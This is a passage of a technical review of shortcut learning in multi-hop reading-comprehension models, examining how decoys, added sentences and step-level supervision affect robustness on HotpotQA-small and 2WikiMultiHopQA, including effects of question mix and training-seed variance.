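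| Two-hop model | Original | 12.97 | 14.11 | −1.14 |
| Two-hop model | Decoys added | 4.99 | 0.21 | 4.78 |

The effect of step labels on the two-hop model changed from slightly negative to clearly positive. A plausible explanation is that word matching worked less well on the training data than before, so the model relied more on what it learned from the labels. If so, the benefit of step labels depends both on the labels and on how well the shortcut works on the training data.

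Decoys can block only the shortcut they imitate. One HotpotQA question asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single paragraph says both that the film was her debut and who produced it. No decoy can make this question require two paragraphs without contradicting the answer.

A large drop in score can also exaggerate how much of a shortcut the new text removes. Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's distractors with real Wikipedia paragraphs that their single-paragraph model found most convincing. The model's score fell from 67.08 to 46.84 F1, but recovered to 60.10 after training on similar distractors. The model still couldn't combine paragraphs, so it must have used other cues within single paragraphs. Even when the distractors had the same entity type as the source paragraphs, such as other people when the question concerns a person, the model scored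 58.42 after retraining.

### Counting a known pattern

Neither method directly gives the number of questions with a particular shortcut. In their 2023 study, Ho and colleagues counted word overlap with a simple rule for bridge questions. Take the five words on each side of the answer and remove common words such as "the" and "in". Call the remaining set S, and let O be the words in S that also appear in the question. The rule flags the question if

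|O| ≥ 2 and |O| / |S| ≥ 0.65.

In an example from Chen and Durrett, a HotpotQA question asks in what city a hotel company connected to the Oberoi family has its head office. The answer sentence ends "with its head office in Delhi". If no text follows, both words in S, "head" and "office", appear in the question, so the ratio is 1 and the rule flags the question. But if the next sentence begins with three uncommon words that aren't in the question, the ratio falls to 2/5 and the rule misses the question, even though the shortcut is just as easy to use.

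The rule flags 56 of 5,791 bridge questions (1.0 per cent) in 2WikiMultiHopQA's development set and 151 of 715 (21.1 per cent) in HotpotQA-small. By this measure, the shortcut is about twenty times as common in HotpotQA-small.

The absolute figures are less reliable than the contrast. Ho and colleagues set the thresholds using 40 examples they labelled by hand. Jiang and Bansal's hand count of 50 HotpotQA bridge questions gave 52 per cent. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since a sample of that size puts the true share between about 38 and 65 per cent. A human judge can notice matching words more than five places from the answer, which the rule ignores. The rule can also flag too many questions, because it doesn't check whether a distractor contains the same words, and if one does, matching them wouldn't single out the answer.

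It also covers only one shortcut. Min and colleagues kept only five words of each HotpotQA question, starting from the question word, and their single-paragraph model still scored 52.13 F1. Five words often reveal little more than the type of answer required, so a dataset with almost no word overlap may still be easy to exploit by matching answer types.

### Setting the proportion

Differences between existing datasets are hard to interpret. 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, for example, differ in much more than word overlap. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, avoid this problem by making two versions of each question, one with a shortcut and one without. They can vary the share of shortcut questions in the training data while keeping the topics and the number of questions the same.

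Two datasets built from SQuAD each have a shortcut version and a harder version. Both use paraphrases made by machine-translating text into German, then Chinese, then back into English. In the first dataset, the shortcut is to pick the only entity that fits the question word, such as the only person in the passage when the question begins with "who". The shortcut version deletes sentences about other people, while the harder version keeps them, so the model has to recognise the paraphrase. In the second dataset, the shortcut is to match words between the question and the answer sentence. The harder version contains only a paraphrase of that sentence, while the shortcut version contains the original as well.

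BiDAF, an older reading model, scored 69 F1 on the first dataset's harder questions when its training data contained no shortcut questions, and 55 when 90 per cent of the training questions had the shortcut. Its score on shortcut questions stayed fairly steady. BERT showed the same tendency, and so did both models on the second dataset.

Lai and colleagues also found that models learn the shortcuts sooner. On the first dataset, BERT needed about 250 training steps to reach 90 F1 on the shortcut version of its training questions and about 350 on the harder version. They suggest that once the shortcut answers most of the training questions, the few that remain do little to make the model learn anything else.

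The experiment controls the proportions only approximately. When the researchers inspected 40 harder questions, 36 were answerable, and only 30 of those required the paraphrase. The two versions in the first dataset also differ in length, because one is missing some sentences. SQuAD questions come with a single passage, so the results may not carry over to multi-hop questions. The experiment also included no step labels, so it shows how the frequency of a shortcut affects learning, but not whether supervision changes that relationship.

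### When an altered test set measures something else

Even a well-designed alteration can lower scores for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, and a common one is unnatural text. The survey by Ho and colleagues lists 15 ways of altering reading-comprehension data and judges that nine produce unnatural examples, including all those that add sentences or paragraphs. An odd name, such as an IT company called Valencia Street Circuit, might cause a model to make errors whether or not it relies on matching words. Automatic paraphrases can be just as odd. In one example from Lai and colleagues, "the most powerful female musician" corresponds to "the most influential music girl".

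Deleting unrelated text as a control can separate these effects. When Tao and colleagues did this on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, accuracy changed by at most half a point, so the larger drops came from losing the evidence. On FalseCoTQA, a harder version of existing questions with false reasoning chains added, the same control lowered accuracy from 63.8 to 59.9 per cent, so part of any drop there comes from deletion itself. A suitable control for decoys would be equally strange paragraphs that don't match the question.

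The alteration may also change the right answer or leave the question without one. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 examples and found no decoy that contradicted the original answer, though with so small a sample the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Lai and colleagues found that 4 of 80 questions (5 per cent) had become unanswerable. Errors at that rate could by themselves produce a larger drop than the 1.6 points on HotpotQA-small. These errors should affect models with and without step labels about equally, so they distort the drops more than the supervision effect.

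Altering a dataset can also introduce a new cue that gives the alteration away. The titles of Jiang and Bansal's decoys came from random articles and appeared nowhere else in the text, so a model trained on decoys could have learned to ignore any paragraph with an isolated title. For each decoy, they therefore added another document that contained the same title. Models trained without this precaution did equally well when tested with it, which suggests that they hadn't relied on the cue. When Trivedi and colleagues trained models to recognise missing evidence, they similarly removed an irrelevant paragraph from the complete version of each question so that its length wouldn't reveal which version it was.

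Finally, an altered set may target a shortcut that hardly exists in the original data. Suppose a model answers all 56 flagged questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA by word overlap, and decoys make it fail every one. Its score on bridge questions would fall by only 1.0 point. If the flagging rule finds most of the cases, any much larger drop must have another cause, and a smaller drop under step supervision would be weak evidence about word overlap. In HotpotQA-small, the same calculation gives a drop of up to 21.1 points, but the results would be less certain because there are only 715 bridge questions. Ho and colleagues therefore concentrated on position bias, which they had found in both datasets.

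## One training method tested on two multi-hop datasets

Ho and colleagues tested whether step labels reduce position bias by training one kind of model on 2WikiMultiHopQA and on HotpotQA-small, with and without the labels. They then added sentences to the test paragraphs to move the original sentences out of their usual positions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the full set of labels reduced the drop in accuracy on every altered version of the test set. On HotpotQA-small, the labels made the drop smaller with some added sentences and larger with others.

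### The model

Several earlier systems used step labels in a pipeline, where one component extracts relations and another uses them to answer. Ho and colleagues instead built a single model that learns all the tasks together, to find out whether learning the steps changes how it answers. The model uses BigBird, a relative of BERT designed for long texts.

A selection stage removes paragraphs that look irrelevant before BigBird reads the text. It follows title matches and hyperlinks, and it uses a ranking model from an earlier system to estimate how likely each paragraph is to contain supporting facts. A ranker can hardly learn this without supporting-fact labels, so even the model trained only on answers depends indirectly on step labels. HotpotQA-small needs no selection because Ho and colleagues gave the model only the source paragraphs, without the distractors. On both datasets, the experiment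 therefore measures what step labels add once most of the irrelevant text is gone.

BigBird processes the question and the remaining paragraphs as one text, and three classifiers use its output. One question in 2WikiMultiHopQA is "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" The sentence classifier should mark the opening sentence about each man as a supporting fact. The relation classifier should link each man to his date of birth. It covers every ordered pair of named entities, so a text with 20 entities has 380 pairs. The answer classifier predicts whether the answer is "yes", "no" or a phrase from the text, and if it is a phrase, where it starts and ends.

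The training loss extends the usual added loss to two kinds of step label:

L = λ_facts · L_facts + λ_triples · L_triples + λ_ans · (L_start + L_end + L_type).

The last three terms penalise errors in the answer's start, end and type. Ho and colleagues set λ_facts to 4, λ_triples to 15 and λ_ans to 1 on both datasets. They chose these weights after several trial runs, without a systematic search. A model trained only on answers has no balance between tasks to adjust, so this tuning may have given the models trained with step labels a slight advantage.

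The answer classifier receives information about which entity each word belongs to, but not the relations the model predicted, so its answer can disagree with them.

Ho and colleagues trained the model in four settings: answers only, answers and supporting facts, answers and triples, and all three (full supervision). When trained on answers and supporting facts, it reached 76.1 F1 on the full version of HotpotQA, slightly above two strong systems based on BERT, which scored 74.8. Versions of those systems based on RoBERTa, an improved BERT, scored 80.8 and 82.2. The model is therefore reasonably representative of systems from its time, but not the best of them.

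### The data and the added sentences

The 2WikiMultiHopQA training set has 167,454 questions, about 46 times as many as the 3,671 in HotpotQA-small. Ho and colleagues tested on the development sets, which have 12,576 and 917 questions respectively.

The triples also differ. 2WikiMultiHopQA has 33 relation labels, while HotpotQA-small has 2,526, even after the researchers merged phrases such as "is in" and "is located in". HotpotQA-small therefore has fewer than 1.5 training questions per label. MuSiQue might have been a better second dataset, but only 2,253 of its 19,938 training questions have triples.

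2WikiMultiHopQA also has an unusual split. When Ho and colleagues built it in 2020, they put every question that a single-hop model could solve into the training set and drew the development questions only from those it had failed. As a result, a model could answer 154,878 of the training questions (92 per cent) without multi-hop reasoning. A model trained on this set has many chances to learn shortcuts, and is then tested on questions where at least some of those shortcuts fail.

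Position bias remains after this filtering. Judging by the positions of the supporting facts, it is stronger in 2WikiMultiHopQA's development set than in HotpotQA-small's. BERT-type models learn such patterns. In *Look at the First Sentence*, training BERT only on SQuAD questions with the answer in the first sentence lowered its performance, and shuffling the sentences in that training data recovered most of the loss.

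To disturb the bias, Ho and colleagues made four debiased versions of each test set by adding one or two sentences to every paragraph:

- **One unrelated sentence**, picked at random from a collection of revised academic writing and between 12 and 20 tokens long.
- **One related sentence**, made from a template that suits the paragraph's subject, such as "[title] is a nice film".
- **Both sentences**, with the related one first.
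- **Both sentences**, with the unrelated one first.

### Drops on the debiased sets

On the unaltered questions, step labels improved scores on both datasets. Full supervision raised EM from 72.03 to 73.60 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and added 1.85 points on HotpotQA-small, close to the gain Yang and colleagues obtained with supporting facts in 2018.

The debiased sets are more informative about shortcuts. The table gives relative drops in EM, averaged over five versions of each set. A negative drop means the score rose.

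| Dataset | Training | Unrelated sentence | Related sentence | Related, then unrelated | Unrelated, then related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answers only | 13.40% | 3.55% | 12.32% | 18.99% |
| | + supporting facts | 11.00% | 4.16% | 11.22% | 17.62% |
| | + triples | 7.73% | 2.80% | 8.38% | 13.12% |
| | + both | 8.86% | 3.16% | 9.09% | 14.53% |
| HotpotQA-small | Answers only | 3.01% | 4.04% | 1.65% | 3.96% |
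| | + supporting facts | 1.13% | −0.51% | 0.08% | 1.77% |
| | + triples | 6.73% | −0.92% | 4.02% | 6.89% |
| | + both | 5.05% | 1.26% | 1.83% | 3.58% |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, full supervision reduced the drop on all four sets, by 3.2 to 4.5 percentage points on the three sets with an unrelated sentence but by only 0.4 points on the set with a related sentence alone. The pattern was the same for F1. With an unrelated sentence, the answer-only model lost about 1,210 of its correct answers and the fully supervised model lost about 820.

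On HotpotQA-small, whether full supervision reduced the drop in EM depended on the set. With an unrelated sentence added, the answer-only model lost about 15 correct answers and the fully supervised model lost about 25. With a related sentence, they lost about 20 and 6, respectively. With two added sentences, their drops in EM were nearly equal. The F1 results were worse for full supervision, which increased the drop on three of the four sets.

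The label types also rank differently on the two datasets. Triples alone gave the smallest drop on all four 2WikiMultiHopQA sets, but the largest on three of the four HotpotQA-small sets. Supporting facts alone helped less than triples on 2WikiMultiHopQA and slightly increased the drop with a related sentence, but on HotpotQA-small they reduced the average drop on every set, in both F1 and EM. A study of HotpotQA-small that tested only one label type would therefore have reported a consistent benefit if it had used supporting facts, but mostly harm if it had used triples.

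Ho and colleagues give two possible reasons for the mixed results on HotpotQA-small. First, the model had barely learned to predict the triples, which may have interfered with its answers. It got the complete set right for only 6.4 per cent of questions, compared with 46.0 per cent on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Second, the position bias may have been too weak to matter. To support this, they trace most of the 2WikiMultiHopQA drop to comparison questions.

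### Did the added sentences test position bias?

Sentence position alone can't explain why some additions caused larger losses than others. Adding one sentence shifts the original text by one sentence whether or not the addition is related, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA the answer-only model lost 13.40 per cent with an unrelated sentence and only 3.55 per cent with a related one. The order of two added sentences also mattered, although the original text shifts equally far either way.

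One likely reason is that the related sentence leaves part of the shortcut intact. 2WikiMultiHopQA includes questions such as "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?", where the answer is a paragraph's title. If the related sentence added to the paragraph is "Tenet is a nice film", the paragraph still opens with its title, and a model that favours first sentences can still find the answer there.

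But the drop was 12.32 per cent when a related sentence came first and an unrelated one followed, so the unrelated sentence lowered the score even when the paragraph opened with its title. Some of this drop may occur because academic prose is out of place in an encyclopedia article. Ho and colleagues had no control set that added equally odd text but left the original sentences in place. Part of the benefit on 2WikiMultiHopQA might therefore be greater tolerance of irrelevant text, which is useful but different from relying less on position.

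The abstract's general conclusion that step labels help to prevent shortcuts rests mainly on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The abstract doesn't mention the mixed results on HotpotQA-small, and the drops of 8.9 and 13.4 per cent that the introduction gives as examples come from one of the 2WikiMultiHopQA sets. All four debiased sets target position bias, so the results don't show whether step labels reduce reliance on word overlap. Ho and colleagues left out matching by answer type because no dataset prevented it.

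### Sub-questions and inverted questions

A model that has learned the steps should be able to answer questions about them. Ho and colleagues tested this by changing the questions but not the paragraphs. For bridge questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, they asked about a single step, such as "Who is the father of Joan of Valois?" For comparison questions, they reversed the comparison, so "Who was born first?" became "Who was born later?"

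The 659 changed questions for HotpotQA-small came from other researchers, who had generated them with a program called Break, Perturb, Build. Crowd workers had checked 134 of them. The table gives EM on the changed questions, with the relative drop from the ordinary test set in brackets.

| Training | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA-small, all 659 | HotpotQA-small, 134 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 37.09 (48.51%) | 40.36 (23.69%) | 37.31 (29.46%) |
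| + supporting facts | 34.26 (52.95%) | 41.73 (23.32%) | 34.33 (36.92%) |
| + triples | 32.67 (54.83%) | 42.79 (21.83%) | 27.61 (49.56%) |
| + both | 34.19 (53.55%) | 40.52 (25.98%) | 31.34 (42.75%) |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, every kind of step label made the results worse. The fully supervised model had a larger drop and a lower final score than the answer-only model, with about 360 fewer correct answers.

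The HotpotQA-small results are less clear. Ho and colleagues write that the answer-only model again had the smallest drop. This is true for the checked questions and, when measured by F1, for all 659 questions. When measured by EM, however, triples alone gave the smallest drop on all 659. On the checked questions, the answer-only model got eight more answers right than the fully supervised model (50 against 42). The drops are also approximate, because they compare a score on all 917 original questions with one on changed versions of some of them.

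In two of its errors, the fully supervised model predicted the intermediate facts correctly but still gave the wrong answer. One changed question asks who directed the film *Polish-Russian War*. According to the text, Xawery Żuławski directed it, and he is the son of another director, Andrzej Żuławski. The model predicted the correct triple, (Polish-Russian War, director, Xawery Żuławski), but answered "Andrzej Żuławski", which would have been right if the question had asked for the director's father. Another question asked which of two films had the director who was born later. The model predicted both directors and both birth dates correctly, but named the film whose director was born first.

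Such failures were common. With full supervision, the model predicted the triples correctly for 6,450 of the 12,576 changed questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, and also gave the right answer to 2,420 of these, or 37.5 per cent. Ho and colleagues describe this as the share of cases in which the triples contributed to the answer, but it is only the share in which both were right. A useful comparison is how often the answer was right when the triples were wrong:

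| Training | Answer correct when triples were right | Answer correct when triples were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and triples | 32.8% | 32.5% |
| Answers, triples and supporting facts | 37.5% | 30.7% |

The figures for wrong triples are calculated from the counts that Ho and colleagues report. The model trained on answers and triples answered correctly about as often when its triples were wrong as when they were right. When the model was also trained on supporting facts, its answer accuracy was about 7 points higher with correct triples. Sub-questions and inverted questions may differ in difficulty, which could hide a stronger link within each type, but the totals provide little evidence that the model used its triples.

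Ho and colleagues suggest that the form of the labels is part of the problem. To predict a triple, the model receives two entities and names the relation between them, whereas a sub-question gives it one entity and a relation in ordinary language and asks for the other entity. For comparison questions, the triples supply the facts to compare, such as the birth dates of Einstein and Lincoln, but no label represents the comparison. Finally, the model does not use the order of the triples, so it does not learn which step comes first. These reasons could explain why the labels failed to help, but not why the model did worse with them on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

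The researchers recommend testing sub-questions as step labels instead. Three of them, Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa, had already tried something similar for questions about dates in *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?* (2022). They added questions about the intermediate steps to examples from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Training on these questions raised performance on the main questions by up to 10.3 F1 points, and using the dataset as extra training data made models more robust. This supports the idea that the form of the label matters, though only for one narrow kind of question. Training on sub-questions also makes models familiar with that form of question, so a later gain on sub-questions would be weaker evidence of better reasoning.

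### Five test sets, one training seed

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the results barely depend on which sentences were added. The fully supervised model had a smaller drop in EM than the answer-only model in all 20 comparisons (four kinds of set, five versions each).

Ho and colleagues describe the corresponding gap on HotpotQA-small as inconsistent across the five versions and take this as a sign that position bias has little effect there. That description fits only the sets with two added sentences, where full supervision reduced the drop in three versions and increased it in two. Full supervision increased the drop in all five versions with one unrelated sentence and reduced it in all five with one related sentence. An unlucky choice of sentences therefore doesn't explain the opposite results on the two single-sentence sets.

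These repetitions don't measure differences between training runs. Ho and colleagues fixed the random seed, which determines factors such as the order of the training examples and the starting weights of new layers, so that others could reproduce their results. The 20 comparisons on each dataset therefore involve the same two trained models. If the answer-only model on 2WikiMultiHopQA happened to be unusually sensitive to added sentences, every comparison would favour step labels. Using the same seed in all four settings doesn't remove this problem, because a different loss changes training from the first update.

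Training runs can differ greatly on tests that target shortcuts. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test data.

McCoy and colleagues then used pairs of sentences that share all their words but differ in meaning. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Accuracy was much more stable in five of the six main categories in their test set, so results on a shortcut test don't always vary this much, but the ordinary scores didn't reveal the variation in the sixth.

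Ordinary scores can also vary with the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.21, or a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, across five seeds on the reading-comprehension task MultiRC. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a language model to reason in Greek with three different seeds, and the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same benchmark. This spread was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

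None of these experiments measures how much BigBird's results vary between runs on Ho and colleagues' datasets, but they show why that variation matters. On HotpotQA-small, full supervision changed the number of lost answers by about 10 in one direction and 14 in the other, and a new seed could plausibly reverse either result. The 2WikiMultiHopQA result is more reliable because it rests on more questions, and because the two models trained with triples, which came from separate runs, both had smaller drops than the answer-only model on all four sets. Each comparison still relies on a single answer-only run.

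Repeating this stage of training with new seeds would cover only part of the uncertainty, because BigBird had already learned from a large amount of general text during pretraining. Yang and Park (2026) varied the pretraining seed in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small models on an artificial task about the positions of cities, then taught each one to calculate angles between lines joining the cities. The models had similar losses after pretraining, but their best accuracy on new combinations of cities ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. The seed of the later stage mattered much less for most of the models they examined further. All of Ho and colleagues' models started from a pretrained BigBird, so even many repetitions of their training would not show whether a different pretrained model would respond to step labels in the same way.

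## Why the two datasets disagree

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, step labels reduced the drop only for comparison questions. Ho and colleagues report scores by question type for the first of the five versions of each debiased set. With one unrelated sentence added to every paragraph, the results on 2WikiMultiHopQA were:

| Question type | Training | Original EM | Debiased EM | Relative drop | Answers lost |
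|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison (5,791) | Answers only | 78.98 | 59.51 | 24.65% | 1,128 |
| | Full supervision | 80.35 | 69.38 | 13.65% | 635 |
| Bridge (6,785) | Answers only | 66.10 | 65.01 | 1.65% | 74 |
| | Full supervision | 67.84 | 65.72 | 3.13% | 144 |

The last column is calculated from the EM scores as correct answers lost minus any gained. Full supervision nearly halved the drop on comparison questions and nearly doubled the small drop on bridge questions. On the other three debiased sets, it also reduced the drop on comparison questions and increased it on bridge questions. Even on bridge questions, the supervised model scored higher after the alteration.

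(The study's appendix gives 5,791 as the number of bridge questions, which is also the basis of the 1.0 per cent figure for word overlap. The scores by type only add up to the published total if 5,791 is the number of comparison questions. With 6,785 bridge questions, the word-overlap figure becomes 0.8 per cent.)

Ho and colleagues attribute the pattern to position bias, since most answers to comparison questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA are in first sentences. Their 2020 question templates help to explain why. The templates compare properties such as dates of birth, occupations, countries and publication dates, which the opening sentence of a Wikipedia article often states. For example, a model needs only the dates in brackets after each man's name to decide whether Einstein or Lincoln was born first.

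### Changing the mix of questions

Comparison questions make up 46 per cent of the 2WikiMultiHopQA test questions but only 22 per cent of those in HotpotQA-small. This difference alone would shrink the benefit of step labels. To see by how much, let c be the share of comparison questions. The answer-only model's scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA are then:

original EM = 78.98c + 66.10(1 − c)

debiased EM = 59.51c + 65.01(1 − c)

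With c = 0.46, these give 72.02 and 62.48, a fall of 9.54 points or 13.3 per cent. The same calculation for the supervised model gives 73.59 and 67.40, a fall of 6.19 points or 8.4 per cent. Both drops match the totals that Ho and colleagues report for this version. Other values of c show what the same two models would have scored on a different mix:

| Share of comparison questions | Drop, answers only | Drop, full supervision | Supervision effect |
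|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 13.3% | 8.4% | 4.8 |
| 22% (as in HotpotQA-small) | 7.4% | 5.8% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 0.0 |
| 0% | 1.7% | 3.1% | −1.5 |

At HotpotQA-small's mix, the supervision effect falls by nearly two-thirds. With fewer than about 10 per cent comparison questions, step labels appear to do harm when judged by the drop, although the models and their answers are the same. The supervised model still has the higher debiased score at every mix, by 0.7 points with no comparison questions and by 9.9 points with only comparison questions.

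The reversal resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. *Omitted Labels Induce Nontransitive Paradoxes in Causality* (2023) gives a medical example in which treated patients improve less often than untreated ones overall because the two groups differ in how ill they are. When both groups have the same mix of severity, treatment has a 30-point advantage. The case here is simpler because both models answered the same questions. With absolute drops, the overall effect must lie between the effects for the two question types, so it can change sign only because those two effects have opposite signs.

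Benchmarks for recent language models can be just as sensitive to their mix of questions. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) grouped the questions in 19 benchmarks by how similarly a model responds to them, then removed questions from over-represented groups. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, often changed significantly, while accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, stayed fairly stable. Accuracy shifted most on benchmarks where models did much better on some groups than on others, as with the drops on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

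### What the mix leaves unexplained

If the mix were the whole explanation, 2WikiMultiHopQA reweighted to 22 per cent comparison questions should give roughly the same supervision effects as HotpotQA-small. The table compares them on the first version of all four debiased sets, using relative drops:

| Added to each paragraph | 2WikiMultiHopQA, actual mix | 2WikiMultiHopQA, reweighted | HotpotQA-small |
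|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 4.8 | 1.7 | −2.4 |
| Related sentence | 0.5 | −0.3 | 3.3 |
| Related, then unrelated | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated, then related | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

After reweighting, the two datasets give similar results when there are two added sentences. This is partly luck, because the average effects over all five versions of these sets on HotpotQA-small were only −0.2 and 0.4. With one added sentence, reweighting predicts the wrong sign in both cases. When the sentence is unrelated, it predicts that step labels help, but they made the drop larger. When the sentence is related, it predicts that they do slight harm, but they made the drop smaller.

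The scores by question type on HotpotQA-small show why. Its test set has 202 comparison questions and 715 bridge questions, few enough to count the lost answers directly. A negative count means the model gained answers.

| Added to each paragraph | Comparison, answers only | Comparison, full supervision | Bridge, answers only | Bridge, full supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 13 | 21 | 8 | 13 |
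| Related sentence | 5 | 7 | 13 | −5 |
| Related, then unrelated | 4 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Unrelated, then related | 16 | 13 | 9 | 5 |

When an unrelated sentence was added on HotpotQA-small, the supervised model's score on comparison questions fell by a relative 18.11 per cent, against 11.41 per cent for the answer-only model. Step labels had helped most on this type of question on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Giving HotpotQA-small the same mix of question types as 2WikiMultiHopQA would therefore widen the disagreement, with drops of 10.4 per cent under full supervision and 6.6 per cent under answer-only training. The datasets also differ on bridge questions, where step labels reduced the drop on three of the four HotpotQA-small sets but increased it on all four 2WikiMultiHopQA sets.

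The gap between 18.11 and 11.41 per cent comes from only eight answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formula for error bars makes them too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, ranges meant to contain the true score 95 per cent of the time did so 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Bayesian ranges for small tests and a separate calculation for each subset of a larger test.

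A rough calculation, which treats the two models' losses as independent and ignores any answers they gained, gives a 95 per cent range for the difference in relative drops. It runs from about 3 points in favour of step labels to about 16 points against them. This range includes no effect but excludes the 11-point benefit on comparison questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA. The datasets therefore differ, unless the gap comes from variation between training runs, which the range doesn't cover.

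Guessing complicates the comparison further. Most comparison questions offer two possible answers, either "yes" and "no" or the two entities, so a model that guesses between them will be right about half the time. On HotpotQA-small, the answer-only model scored 56.44 EM on these questions before any alteration. This is close to chance, so the alterations could remove little except lucky guesses, and some of the 13 and 21 lost answers may be guesses that changed when the text did. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, adding two sentences (unrelated, then related) lowered the same kind of model's score from 78.98 to 51.13, removing almost all of its advantage over chance.

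The comparison category also differs between the datasets. Across 2WikiMultiHopQA as a whole, about two-fifths of comparison questions first require finding two intermediate entities. HotpotQA has no separate class for such questions. They have four source paragraphs instead of two, so adding a sentence to every paragraph adds at least twice as much text.

### Weighing the other differences

The mix of questions is one of several differences that could have affected the results:

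| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA-small |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison questions in the test set | 46% | 22% |
| Position bias | Stronger | Weaker |
| Training questions | 167,454 | 3,671 |
| Relation labels | 33 | 2,526 |
| Questions with every triple predicted correctly | 46.0% | 6.4% |
| Paragraphs supplied | Those kept by a selection stage | Source paragraphs only |
| Origin of the questions | Templates | Crowd workers |

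Position bias has the best support, because the difference between question types within 2WikiMultiHopQA is also evidence for it. The same two models answered both types, so neither training set size nor the number of relation labels can explain why step labels helped with only one. They helped with the type where the answer-only model's performance had dropped more. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, however, because an unusually large drop in the single answer-only run would also make the effect of supervision look larger.

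Other experiments suggest that a weaker bias might have little effect on a model's scores, even if it is easy to see in the data. In *Look at the First Sentence*, BERT trained only on SQuAD questions with answers in the first sentence scored 85.81 F1 on test questions of that kind and 12.12 on the rest. When BERT trained on all of SQuAD, where about a third of the answers are in the first sentence, the two scores were 88.68 and 88.61.

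*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) reports that models that pick answers out of a text prefer the position shortcut when several shortcuts work equally well, but need fewer counterexamples to avoid that shortcut than to avoid matching words or answer types. A model trained on HotpotQA-small may therefore have seen enough answers outside the first sentence to stop relying on position, but still match words, a shortcut the added sentences leave possible.

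This would explain a supervision effect near zero on HotpotQA-small, but not why step labels consistently had opposite effects on the two datasets when a single sentence was added. The evidence for how strong the bias is is also indirect, because Ho and colleagues measured it in the test questions, whereas a model learns it from the training questions. The two sets of questions differ by design on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose test set contains only questions that a single-hop model had failed.

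**The size of the training set** affects how reliable the HotpotQA-small results are. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* found that changing the seed barely affected accuracy on QQP and QNLI, with standard deviations of about 0.3 and 0.4 points, compared with over 4 points on its least stable task. It suggests larger datasets as one likely reason for the stability on QQP and QNLI. If dataset size has the same effect here, retraining with a different seed would change the HotpotQA-small results much more than the 2WikiMultiHopQA results.

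A small training set doesn't obviously make step labels harmful, though. On unaltered questions, they raised F1 by 3.0 points on HotpotQA-small, where training data was scarce, and by 1.5 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Ross and colleagues also found that training with rationales could improve robustness when there was little data. From these results alone, one would have expected step labels to improve robustness more on HotpotQA-small.

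The relation labels may have made the triples too hard to learn. When Inoue and colleagues had qualified workers write triples for 100 questions, the relations scored only 55.5 F1 for similarity to one reference annotation, and 70.0 against the best match of three. Ho and colleagues picked one of the three annotations at random for each question, so even a model that understood the text perfectly would often have worded the relations differently. Inoue and colleagues had also intended their triples for use after a model had learned to answer questions from a large dataset, but the model in this experiment had to learn both tasks from 3,671 questions.

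The weights in the training loss may have made this worse. On HotpotQA-small, weighting triples 15 times as heavily as answers put most of the emphasis on a task the model could barely learn. The best weight for supporting facts was 4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 7 on the full HotpotQA, but training on HotpotQA-small also used 4. These settings may have suited 2WikiMultiHopQA better.

**Poor triple prediction** is one of the explanations that Ho and colleagues offer for the mixed results. If it were right, training on triples alone should have hurt comparison questions at least as much as training on everything. The counts of lost answers with an unrelated sentence don't fit this:

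| Training on HotpotQA-small | Comparison answers lost | Bridge answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 13 | 8 |
| + supporting facts | 10 | 10 |
| + triples | 13 | 18 |
| + both | 21 | 13 |

The model trained with triples alone lost ten extra bridge answers but no extra comparison answers. With supporting facts alone, the loss on comparison questions was slightly smaller. With both, the extra losses were on comparison questions instead of bridge questions. A complicated interaction between the labels could produce this pattern, but so could random variation between four training runs.

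The missing distractors probably made other shortcuts more useful. Min and colleagues traced many single-paragraph solutions to weak distractors, and HotpotQA-small has no distractors. A model can then often find the answer by its type, and a sentence of academic prose is unlikely to add another candidate of that type. This would make the drops small under any training method, but it doesn't explain why step labels would increase them.

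### Why two datasets cannot identify the cause

Suppose, for simplicity, that each difference between the datasets adds a fixed amount to the supervision effect. With an unrelated sentence, the effect in the first version was 4.8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and −2.4 on HotpotQA-small. The table of differences has seven rows, so the data provide one equation with seven unknowns:

d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇ = −7.3 (before rounding)

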